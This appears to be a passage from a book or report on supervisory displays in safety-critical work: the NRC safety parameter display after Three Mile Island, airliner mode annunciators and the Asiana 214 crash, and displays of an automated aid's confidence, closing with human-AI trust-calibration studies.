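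The display had to show, continuously and concisely, the variables that control-room operators need to judge quickly whether the plant is safe, and it had to be placed where they could conveniently use it. It would also run in normal operation, but its main purpose was to help the crew decide, in abnormal and emergency conditions, whether to act to prevent core damage. The NRC thought this help could be particularly important in the first phase of an accident. Each plant chose its own variables and had to justify in writing that they were sufficient for a wide range of events. The variables had to cover at least five safety functions.

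The readings from Three Mile Island show the reasoning behind this list. Most of the evidence reached the control room within 20 minutes, but on separate instruments and among the alarms. Sorted by safety function, some of it looks like this:

| Safety function | Evidence at Three Mile Island | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Neutron count in the core above normal | 4:20 a.m. |
| Core cooling and heat removal | Coolant pressure falling while its temperature stayed constant | By about 4:05 |
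| Integrity of the coolant system | Alarm for high water in the containment building's sump | 4:11 |
| Radioactivity control | Radiation alarms in the containment building | By about 6:00 |
| Containment conditions | Temperature and pressure rising rapidly | About 4:20 |

An operator who sees this pattern can tell that the reactor is losing coolant without knowing which valve has failed. But the crew would still have had to interpret the readings. The neutron count was high because steam bubbles had displaced water in the core, and a crew could have mistaken this for a problem with reactivity. A summary display also reproduces any errors in its inputs. If a designer had fed it the signal from the valve light, it would have shown the same error.

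The NRC treated the display as an addition to the main control panels, which already had to give operators everything they needed for safe operation. The display therefore did not have to withstand an earthquake or keep working after the failure of any single component, as safety-grade instruments must. These exemptions made quick installation possible, which the NRC called a design goal of primary importance. Plants still had to isolate the display electrically from the safety systems and train operators to handle accidents both with and without it. The NRC also suggested that a good display might make extensive changes to the control room unnecessary, even though the display was held to a lower standard than the panels around it.

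### What the regulator found in the control rooms

The NRC did not normally inspect a display before a plant began using it. In mid-1985 it surveyed six operating plants, chosen to represent the main types of reactor and display, and it reported the results in *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986). Orders or licence conditions required five of the six plants to have a working display. All five had declared their displays operational, but two of those displays were not.

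| Problem | Plants (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Serious problems with availability | 3 |
| Invalid data or alarms that could mislead users | 3 |
| No defined role in emergencies and no identifiable primary user | 3 |
| Operators felt inadequately trained to use it | 3 |
| Lack of management support | 2 |
| Faults in documentation, testing or control of software changes | 5 |

None of the plants with availability problems kept records of the display's performance, so the inspectors had to rely on what users and technical staff told them. One person said, "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure."

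Most of the misleading values came from poor upkeep. When engineers changed the level at which an alarm should sound, nobody entered the new level in the display's software, and staff did not routinely check the display's calibration. At one plant, programmers were still debugging the software while the display was supposedly in service. Plants would normally put a warning tag on a faulty instrument and repair it, but the NRC found that nobody had done so for this software. At another plant, people outside the control room routinely changed and interrupted the screens without telling the crew. A plant therefore has to maintain a display's validity, because a display that is correct when installed becomes wrong as the plant changes.

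Some operators told the inspectors that they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. The NRC considered them justified in avoiding displays that gave unreliable data. Their distrust of the display itself was well calibrated, in the sense used earlier. It may persist after the display is repaired, however, because operators who ignore it will not notice that it has improved.

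The survey also found problems that better data would not have fixed. Senior managers at one plant said that using the display was optional in all plant conditions, and the operators there did not know who, if anyone, was supposed to watch it. At another plant, the display took between three seconds and several minutes to respond to a command. NRC staff had observed that users generally interpret a delay of more than ten seconds as a breakdown and may then make mistakes trying to correct it.

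Six plants are a small sample, but later inspections found similar problems. In nearly 40 audits, about 70% of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed at least one of the basic requirements. The auditors found no serious safety concerns and noted good features as well as bad ones, so a display that failed a requirement was not necessarily useless. In 1989 the NRC sent the plants a status report, NUREG-1342, with a checklist for their displays. The NRC's *Task I.D* explains that the report gave the staff's view of acceptable practice but set no new requirements.

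In about 1990 the NRC counted 13,665 of the 13,863 applicable post-accident requirements, or almost 99%, as implemented at the 114 licensed reactors, though its staff had only recently reviewed discrepancies in the records on this display. Given the 1985 survey, a count of installed displays is poor evidence of how many crews had one that worked and used it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Using SPDS to bring Soviet designed reactors closer to Western level safety* describes the display's use abroad after the Chernobyl accident, when joint reviews found the instrumentation of one type of Soviet-designed reactor insufficient by Western standards.

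### Why the accident record cannot settle the matter

No US power reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. The Kemeny Commission noted that, based on a 1974 federal safety study's estimates, such an accident should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that US plants had accumulated by 1979. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, 114 reactors would have one about every three and a half years. Either the estimate was much too high or something the industry changed has reduced the risk.

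The historical record cannot show whether the display improved what operators did, because much else changed in the same period. The NRC document that required the display also required a review of each control room's design, emergency centres outside the control room, and new emergency procedures that crews could follow without first diagnosing the event. Plants also improved their instruments and training. The rule applied to every plant, so there was no group of similar plants without the display for comparison. The history is good evidence about how such displays get installed, how they go wrong and whether crews use them. To test whether a display improves what operators do, researchers have to vary the display and hold the rest of the control room constant, which they can do in a simulator.

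### Displays that show physical constraints

The most relevant simulator evidence concerns a different type of overview display, based on ecological interface design. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out this method in the early 1990s to help operators handle events that nobody anticipated. The designer identifies the physical laws and purposes that constrain the plant in every event and makes those constraints visible, whereas a conventional designer lists the events that might occur and works out what an operator would need to see in each.

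The method begins with an analysis of the plant at several levels, from its purposes (such as generating power safely) through balances of mass and energy down to individual pumps and valves. This determines what the display must show. The form of the display is then based on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. People act on skill when they respond almost automatically, on rules when they match a familiar sign to a known procedure, and on knowledge when they have to reason from how the system works. Graphics should let operators work by skill or rules where possible, and support reasoning when no rule fits.

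In a power plant's condenser, seawater cools steam back into water, and the heat the steam loses must match the heat the seawater gains. Separate gauges can both read within their normal ranges when these quantities no longer match. A display that draws them side by side shows the mismatch before either value reaches an alarm limit. At Three Mile Island, the useful relationship to display would have been the one between pressure and the boiling point of water. The operators had readings of both pressure and temperature but had to combine them in their heads. A graph of temperature against pressure, with the boiling curve drawn in, would have shown the coolant reaching the curve within six minutes.

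Ecological displays still depend on sensors, but they offer some protection against faulty ones. A false reading, like a plant fault, usually upsets a balance shown on the display. The operator must then work out whether the plant or the sensor is at fault.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays with six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor. The tests took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in a full simulator of the crews' own plant. The displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern each crew's turbine operator. The operators used three types of display: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some graphics and small trend charts, and the ecological displays. The alarms were the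 same with all three.

Each crew went through six scenarios, and plant procedures could resolve the disturbances in only three of them. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the disturbance for 30 to 40 minutes. An expert watched and awarded 0 to 3 points for each action that specialists had defined in advance. The score therefore measured how well operators monitored the plant and responded to problems, including the early steps of diagnosing a fault, but not how often they named the right fault.

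The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. The three-way interaction between display type, scenario type and phase was statistically significant after adjusting for workload (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in scores. Averaged over all conditions, display type made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

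This is where a continuous display should help most, since alarms and procedures can guide operators the rest of the time. But the theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm in the same scenarios, and none appeared. Lau and colleagues suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out plans they had already made, using controls that were identical for all three displays. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Judging by the design, each display also had only six scores in the decisive condition, one per crew, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The ecological displays did show an advantage, though, even with only about seven hours of operator training before the test and against traditional displays whose layout came from the operators' own plant.

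Burns, Jamieson and colleagues reported a similar pattern for situation awareness. They found a benefit in scenarios beyond those the plant was designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but no benefit where procedures were available. These results come from the same experiment, so they support the finding but are not an independent replication. Researchers have since built a driving display on the same principles, and others have used nuclear simulators to test how much an automated system should show about its own actions.

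Neither analysis compared an ecological display with a safety parameter display, so the experiment does not show that the NRC should have required a different design. The setting also favoured any display that works better when operators pay attention. The crews came to a laboratory for three days, and an alarm sounded within about ten minutes of the start of every scenario, so their vigilance had little time to fade.

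## Mode displays in airliner cockpits

Airline pilots supervise much of their automation through a few short labels at the top of a flight instrument, whereas the turbine operators at Halden worked with whole screens of graphics. Researchers have recorded where pilots looked when a label was wrong and what they did next. These records can help distinguish people who never looked at a display from those who looked but did not understand it.

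### Modes and how they change

An autopilot steers an aircraft, and an autothrottle sets its engine thrust. Each has several modes, which determine what target the system holds and how. In the Boeing 777's "flight level change" mode, for example, the aircraft flies to an altitude that the pilot has set in advance. According to an article from Informa Markets, it uses climb thrust to reach a higher altitude and idle thrust to reach a lower one. The same button can therefore start a climb or a descent, depending on the altitude set.

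Pilots select modes on a control panel below the windscreen, but the active modes appear on a separate strip called the flight mode annunciator. The strip runs along the top of the primary flight display, which also shows airspeed, altitude and the aircraft's attitude, and it has separate fields for thrust, roll and pitch. On Boeing airliners, a box surrounds the name of a new mode for ten seconds, and the name remains while the mode is active, so the strip is a continuous state representation. It fits the working definition of a secondary display only loosely, because it shares a screen with the instruments pilots fly by. If anything, this should make it easier to monitor than a separate screen.

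Modes also change without a pilot's command. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* attributes these changes to sensor input, coupling between systems and instructions that designers built in. For instance, an autopilot switches from climbing to level flight when it reaches its set altitude. Coupling means that a change in one system, such as the autopilot, can trigger a change in another, such as the autothrottle.

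Vertical navigation (VNAV) flies a profile of climbs and descents that the pilots have entered in the flight computer. According to *Cognitive Engineering View of VNAV* (2000), pressing the VNAV button during descent or approach can engage any of six trajectories, and the system then switches between them automatically as the situation changes. Boeing's mode display has three main labels for VNAV (VNAV SPD, VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT), so a single label has to cover more than one kind of behaviour.

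Mode awareness means knowing which modes are engaged and what the aircraft will do as a result. The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should be able to answer three questions at any time: what they told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they planned for it to do next. A pilot who has lost mode awareness may get an automation surprise, when the aircraft does something the pilot did not expect. (Drivers can have the same trouble with adaptive cruise control.)

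### Twenty pilots and a wrong mode

Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes during a simulated flight and published the study in a journal in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the design before the results were available. The ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines and flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator, with real airline checklists, instructions from air traffic control, and a second pilot who worked for the experimenters.

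The researchers staged a series of events to test the pilots' monitoring. Controllers changed the runway and altitudes, and directed the aircraft off its programmed route so that pilots had to re-engage VNAV. The strip showed a false label three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the modes behave.

The pilots monitored basic flight values such as airspeed much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check the labels after selecting a mode, and often missed changes the automation made by itself.

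In the most informative event, the aircraft was cruising in a real but unsuitable mode. It was in VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude, but needed to be in VNAV PTH to start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and seven apparently never looked at it.

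If a more conspicuous label had made all 20 pilots look, about six might have corrected the mode, only two more than did so. This rough estimate assumes that the four pilots who acted had also looked at the label, which brings the number who looked to 13, and that the same proportion of all 20 would have acted. Thirteen pilots are too few for a precise figure, and a bolder label might also have made people think harder about it. Still, on the assumption that the four had looked, more pilots looked without correcting the mode (nine) than failed to look (seven).

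Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level. Mumaw and Billman suggest that a pilot who looked at the label without acting may not have noticed which VNAV label it was, or may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode would do. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge. They concluded that gaps in understanding and poor visibility of the system's state both contributed.

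The false labels are harder to interpret because a pilot who trusted the other instruments could safely ignore a wrong label when the aircraft was flying as intended. The VNAV ALT event avoids this problem because the label was accurate and the mode had consequences. The study design may also have exaggerated the failure rate, since a real second pilot might have caught some of the errors.

### Why a visible label goes unseen

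Pilots look where they expect to find information they need. A pilot who has just pressed a mode button expects that mode to engage, so checking the mode display seems to add little. Expectation can also stop people from seeing what is in front of them. Mumaw and Billman cite a 1999 experiment in which almost half the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit. They compare this to the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check did not reveal that the flaps were not set for take-off.

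The change is also small and makes no sound. VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT differ by three letters. Peripheral vision can draw the eye to a new label because it is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness, but Sarter reports an experiment in which people detected such changes significantly less often against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

Gaps in pilots' knowledge make both problems worse. Mumaw's presentation describes training for new aircraft types that covered only the basics of the automation and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they got too little feedback about the system's state to work out its rules. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown the aircraft in service for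 about three months.

A pilot who does not know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change, so some failures to look are also failures of understanding. The seven pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT may have had the same gap in knowledge as some of the nine who did look. Telling pilots to look at the strip more often would not fill that gap.

A recorded look at the mode display doesn't guarantee that the pilot was paying attention to it. The pilot may have been listening to a complicated radio instruction or thinking about a holiday. Mumaw and Billman therefore say the right control action is perhaps the best evidence of awareness, because it shows that no earlier step failed. They also recommend checking what the pilot understood, since people sometimes take the right action for the wrong reason.

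The effect of these lapses on safety is harder to establish. Mumaw and Billman describe an industry analysis of 18 accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's state. In every case, the crew's attention had moved away from managing the flight path before they lost awareness. But the analysts selected these events because awareness had failed, so the analysis cannot show how often pilots miss a mode change without harm.

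### Vibration and peripheral light

Since pilots have so much to look at, Sarter and colleagues tried signals they could notice without looking directly at them. In an experiment published in 1999, Aaron Sklar and Sarter gave pilots a wrist-worn device that vibrated when an automation mode changed. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes the 21 participants as certified flight instructors who averaged more than 600 flying hours. A third had only the usual visual labels, a third only the vibration, and a third both.

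Pilots with only the labels noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. The vibration groups responded to one event in about two seconds, compared with about five for the label group, and they were about one second faster for most other events.

In a 2001 study, Mark Nikolic and Sarter used a similar simulator to test two cues for peripheral vision, a more conspicuous version of the existing mode strip and a coloured band across the bottom of both monitors. Both cues raised detection rates and shortened response times compared with the ordinary labels, but Sarter reports that pilots using them still missed a considerable number of changes. Vibration had the greatest advantage when pilots were busiest, and its detection rate stayed almost perfect while they were managing the automation.

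Compared with the ordinary labels, none of the cues measurably worsened how well pilots followed the flight path or detected other events, such as nearby aircraft. The cues also carried a little information about what had changed. The device vibrated on the inner wrist for one kind of mode change and on the outer wrist for another, and pilots confused the two in seven of 168 cases, or about 4%. The peripheral lights used different colours, and pilots confused them in only one of 576 cases.

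These are strong results for noticing mode changes, but the test conditions made noticing easier. The experimenters had asked the pilots to detect mode changes, which removed much of the difficulty of noticing a change they didn't expect. The pilots also saw many changes in an hour, whereas unexpected ones are rare over months of flying. Distinguishing two kinds of change is also much easier than knowing what a mode will do ten minutes later. Nine of the Boeing 747 pilots had already looked at the label, and a vibration might only have prompted them to look again.

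The cues also have physical limits. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using for something else, such as moving the controls, and Sarter warned that the aircraft's own vibration could mask the signal. Stress and heavy workload can narrow the field of vision, which would make a peripheral light harder to notice when pilots most need it. Sarter notes, though, that people trained to divide their attention seem less affected.

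### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco International Airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the accident partly to an autothrottle mode that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. An experienced captain who was new to the 777 was flying, and the instructor in the next seat was supervising a trainee for the first time.

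The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. The trainee selected flight level change, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. But less than a minute earlier, according to Rosenkrans, the trainee had set an altitude of 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. The trainee did not call out the change of mode as the airline's procedures required, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

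The trainee then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control airspeed. Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. He adds that Boeing created the mode to give pilots more control over thrust.

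The following table combines figures from Cox, from the NTSB's report and from the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation.

| Height | Airspeed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 169 knots | Thrust was at idle, and stayed there for 70 seconds |
| 500 feet | 137 knots | Speed was on target, but the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700 |
| About 200 feet | Below target | The crew became aware that they were low and slow |
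| 90 feet | 110 knots | The instructor said "speed" and added thrust, too late to climb away |

Cox reports that thrust was added 28 seconds after the speed first fell below 137 knots. Rosenkrans reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. If these times all run from the same moment, the instructor acted about 11 seconds after noticing. A better mode display would not have shortened this delay, which investigators thought might be due to surprise and confusion over roles, since each pilot believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

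It is also unclear whether noticing the word HOLD would have been enough. The trainee believed that the autothrottle would resume control of the speed and always maintain a safe minimum. The 777 has a feature that engages the autothrottle when speed drops too low, but it does not work in HOLD. Cox found that many other 777 pilots did not know this, and that the manufacturer's manual was unclear. One instructor at the airline had taught the exception to a class that included the trainee, but the airline never added it to its manuals. The trainee might therefore have looked at HOLD and seen nothing wrong, as the nine 747 pilots did with VNAV ALT.

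A wrist vibration might also have failed to alert the trainee, who was moving the thrust levers when the mode changed. Flight instructors in Sklar and Sarter's experiment sometimes missed vibrations on an arm that was working the controls. The trainee's instructor would have been more likely to feel the vibration.

A second mode rule could have prevented the accident. If both flight directors (guidance displays that show pilots how to steer) had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the speed at 137 knots. According to the NTSB's slides, Boeing's manuals for 777 flight crews did not mention this. The airline's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor loosely followed this practice after the autopilot was off, but the two switches were never off at the same moment.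 A small difference in the order of two switch movements therefore determined whether anything was controlling the speed, and the mode label was the only sign of the result.

The unnoticed mode was one cause among several. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, before any mode was wrong. It goes on to the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The board also listed five contributing factors:

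- the complexity of the automatic systems, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training
- the crew's non-standard communication about those systems
- the trainee's inadequate training in visual approaches
- the instructor's inadequate supervision
- fatigue

The crew also had accurate information that did not depend on modes. The weather was clear, lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low, and the airspeed display was correct. Cox argues that adding normal approach thrust at 500 feet would have led to a safe landing. But the crew expected the autothrottle to control the speed, so they did not check the airspeed enough. The airline's policy of using as much automation as possible probably reinforced that expectation. It also gave pilots little practice in flying by hand, and the NTSB thought that with more practice the trainee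 would probably have recognised the falling speed and added power.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration to require better training on autothrottle modes and to review how the 777's automatic flight system controls airspeed. It also asked for a panel to develop requirements for a low-energy alert suited to each phase of flight. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise, when a crew has height to spare. Near the ground, the board said, an alert may need to account for speed, height and the time engines take to respond.

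Such an alert would warn pilots of the consequence in any mode, so they would not need to know what HOLD means. The limit is hard to choose because aircraft fly low and slow on every landing. An alert that sounds early enough to help may also sound on many normal approaches, and pilots may learn to ignore it.

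## A confidence display for an in-flight icing aid

Pilots learn to ignore alerts that are often wrong, but they could still use them if they could tell which ones to believe. Sarter's group at Ohio State University explored this with an in-flight icing aid that engineers at the University of Illinois were developing. The group displayed the aid's confidence, which was its estimate of how likely its current advice was to be right.

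### Ice on the wing or on the tail

An iced wing can stall, or lose much of its lift, at a speed that would normally be safe. The tail can stall too. It normally pushes down to balance the aircraft, so when it stalls the nose drops suddenly. *Tailplane Icing and Aircraft Performance Degradation* (Perkins and Rieke, 1992) describes how ice on the tail reduces the margin before a stall and impairs control. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tail stall the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other makes the stall worse, possibly near the ground.

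Pilots mostly detect ice by looking for it. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of respondents relied mainly on visual checks. Only 386 of the 6,407 pilots who received the survey replied, so the exact figure is uncertain. But pilots cannot always see the tail, and they have no reason to look for ice until they suspect it.

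The Illinois engineers wanted to detect ice by its effects on the whole aircraft, since ice adds drag and changes how an aircraft responds to its controls. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used measurements such as airspeed, control positions and the forces on control surfaces to estimate how badly ice had degraded the aircraft. In simulated level flight, the error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. Bragg and colleagues warned that this accuracy depended on an accurate model of the control-surface forces, which might not be available in practice. A version without those forces was less precise but still rarely made large errors.

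The proposed cockpit screen had a strip to draw the pilot's attention, similar to the coloured band that Nikolic and Sarter tested for mode changes. It also showed where the ice was, how its severity was changing and how reliable the aid was at that moment. The project closed when its funding ran out in 2003, according to the University of Illinois' *Smart Ice Management System*. The experiments with pilots therefore concern how people use such an aid. The researchers controlled how often its advice was right, so the results don't measure how well the network would have worked in flight.

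### Status displays and command displays

A status display for icing shows where the ice is and leaves the pilot to choose the response, while a command display shows the pilot what to do. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two displays in 2001 with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved and shook like an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

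Both displays helped pilots when the aid was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and their performance suffered most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues, who don't separate the two displays, report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

If those rates hold for icing encounters generally, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of encounters (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. These are rough estimates. The exact stall rate with inaccurate information was 88.89%, or eight ninths, so it may come from a small number of flights.

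One plausible reason commands do more harm is that a pilot can follow "pull up" without working out a response. A pilot who reads "tail ice" has to work one out, and may notice in doing so that the symptoms don't fit. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. But they also favoured status displays where a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall near the ground meets both conditions, so their advice doesn't settle which display to use.

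### Confidence that changes with each case

Pilots using a status display must still decide whether to believe it. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether showing an icing aid's changing confidence would help them decide. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to Price (2012) in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other group saw a graph of the aid's confidence in the current case and the previous four.

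The group with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Its pilots estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. Price adds that the group with the single figure made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, especially when the workload was high.

The reversals are probably the most important of these results. A pilot who has started the wrong recovery can still abandon it and save the aircraft, but must first doubt the original diagnosis. A low confidence reading gives the pilot a reason to doubt that diagnosis in particular, which an overall reliability of 70% does not.

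The graph also encouraged pilots to reject advice based on confidence alone. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that McGuirl and Sarter's pilots commonly said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This protected them from many of the aid's errors, but it also led them to reject correct advice that had low confidence. The display therefore reduced misuse of the aid but caused some disuse.

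We don't know whether the graph took attention from other tasks. The 30 pilots, all instructors, also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it every time. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price objects that a test everyone fails cannot show a difference between groups, which seems right.

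Neither group flew without the aid, so the experiment shows that pilots do better with changing confidence than with a single figure, but not that they do better with the aid than without it. The 2001 stall rates make it uncertain whether an aid that is right 70% of the time would help. The experiment also assumed that the confidence display was accurate, because McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". The Illinois network estimated how severe the icing was but not how likely that estimate was to be wrong, so engineers would have needed another way to produce the confidence figure.

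### Why an average of 70% cannot guide a single decision

Suppose an aid gives a diagnosis of wing ice, tail ice or no ice in each of 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. A pilot working alone would be right 65% of the time, in easy and hard cases alike. If the pilot knows only the aid's overall accuracy, the best policy is to follow the aid every time, which gives 70 correct diagnoses. The 70% figure is the same in every case, so it cannot help the pilot find the 30 errors. A pilot who follows the aid in 70 cases picked at random and decides alone in the other 30 will be right only about 68 or 69 times.

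Now suppose the 100 cases include 60 strong ones, in which the aid is right 90% of the time, and 40 weak ones, in which it is right 40% of the time. The aid's average accuracy is still 70%. The pilot follows the aid whenever its displayed confidence is above 65% and decides alone otherwise. All the numbers here are invented.

| Displayed confidence | Cases in which the pilot follows the aid | Right by following | Right by deciding alone | Total right |
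|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every case | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Accurate: 90% in strong cases, 40% in weak ones | 60 | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Overstated: 90% in strong cases, 80% in weak ones | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Random: 90% in any 60 cases, 40% in the rest | 60 | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| Reversed: 40% in strong cases, 90% in weak ones | 40 | 16 | 39 | 55 |

Displaying accurate confidence adds ten correct diagnoses without improving the aid itself. If the display overstates confidence in the weak cases, the pilot follows the aid every time and the whole benefit disappears. Random confidence is slightly worse than none. With reversed confidence, the pilot does worse than a pilot with no aid.

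The failures differ in whether the pilot could learn to correct for them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Overstated and reversed confidence both keep that separation, so a pilot who worked out the pattern could still get 80 cases right. Random confidence removes it, and no amount of experience would make the display useful. In the reversed-confidence condition of the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), an ideal observer could still judge with 97% accuracy whether the AI was right. But an ideal observer already knows about the reversal, while a person has to discover it from feedback. A pilot who rarely meets severe ice gets very little feedback.

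Even accurate confidence helps only if the pilot can do better than the aid on the weak cases. If those cases are also hard for the pilot, who gets only 40% of them right, deciding alone adds 16 correct diagnoses instead of 26, and the total returns to 70.

### Later experiments with displayed confidence

McGuirl and Sarter's result has not generalised well. Several later experiments found that people respond to displayed confidence without making better decisions overall.

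Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 students one second to search an image for a military target. An aid then displayed a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25% that a target was present, and these figures matched how often a target was actually there. With clear images, students reported a target in about 77%, 52% and 34% of cases, so their answers followed the display closely. But when no target was there, they reported one 63% of the time when the aid displayed 75%, compared with 36% when they had no aid.

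Spain and Bliss regard the extra false alarms as a form of automation bias. This is only partly convincing, since it makes sense to report more targets when targets are more likely. Judging by their averages, students were right in about 70% of cases when the aid's confidence was 75%. They would have been right in 75% if they had reported a target every time. By that measure, the students gave the aid too little weight, although false alarms could matter far more than misses in a real targeting task.

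The aid's description also affected how students used its confidence. When images were poor and the aid displayed 75% confidence, students who believed they had an advanced "expert" system reported more targets than those who believed theirs was obsolete (20.3 against 17.8 out of 24).

Price tested several confidence displays, including facial expressions, with people who were choosing prescription-drug plans with an aid's help. None of them changed trust or performance compared with no display. Because of this result, and because accurate confidence estimates are difficult to produce, Price recommends testing any such display against a control group without one before building it into a product.

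Tatasciore and colleagues ran a larger test with 131 students, who chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, a label also showed whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The label had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or any other outcome. But students who saw it were less willing to agree with the aid when it was only somewhat confident. They rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice and took longer to decide, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In the same experiment, showing the reasons behind the advice did improve accuracy, which is relevant to agents that state uncertainty along with their plans.

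The pilots' results may differ from the students' because the tasks were different. A pilot who starts a recovery can feel whether it is working, and a low confidence reading is a reason to change the recovery while there is still time. The students made only one choice per mission. The two verbal labels may also have been too coarse. Neither explanation has direct support. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, describe mixed results in other settings too. Uncertainty information improved performance with a memory aid, but users of a form-filling tool made more errors with reliability indicators than without them.

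The most extensive recent evidence is even less favourable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, with an AI assistant's help. Different groups saw different combinations of search results, selected evidence, the assistant's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. People relied too much on the assistant when its help included verdicts and confidence scores, but not when they saw only search results and extracts of evidence. The verdict may have contributed as much as the score, since the harmful forms of help included both. The pattern resembles Sarter and Schroeder's, in which the most directive help did the most harm when it was wrong. Search results are even less directive than a status display, because they leave the person to make the diagnosis as well as choose the response.

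The AI's confidence can also be useful without being displayed. In the same work, combining the AI's ratings with people's according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. In the icing example, software could apply the pilot's rule, using the aid's diagnosis in the 60 strong cases and asking the pilot in the other 40. That would also give 80 correct diagnoses, and the pilot would not have to interpret a percentage during an emergency. It would still fail in the same ways if the confidence were wrong.

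### Cues that appear only when trust looks wrong

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a cue that appears only when a person's behaviour suggests too much trust. They recruited 194 people online to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. Many steered the drone off course and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis.

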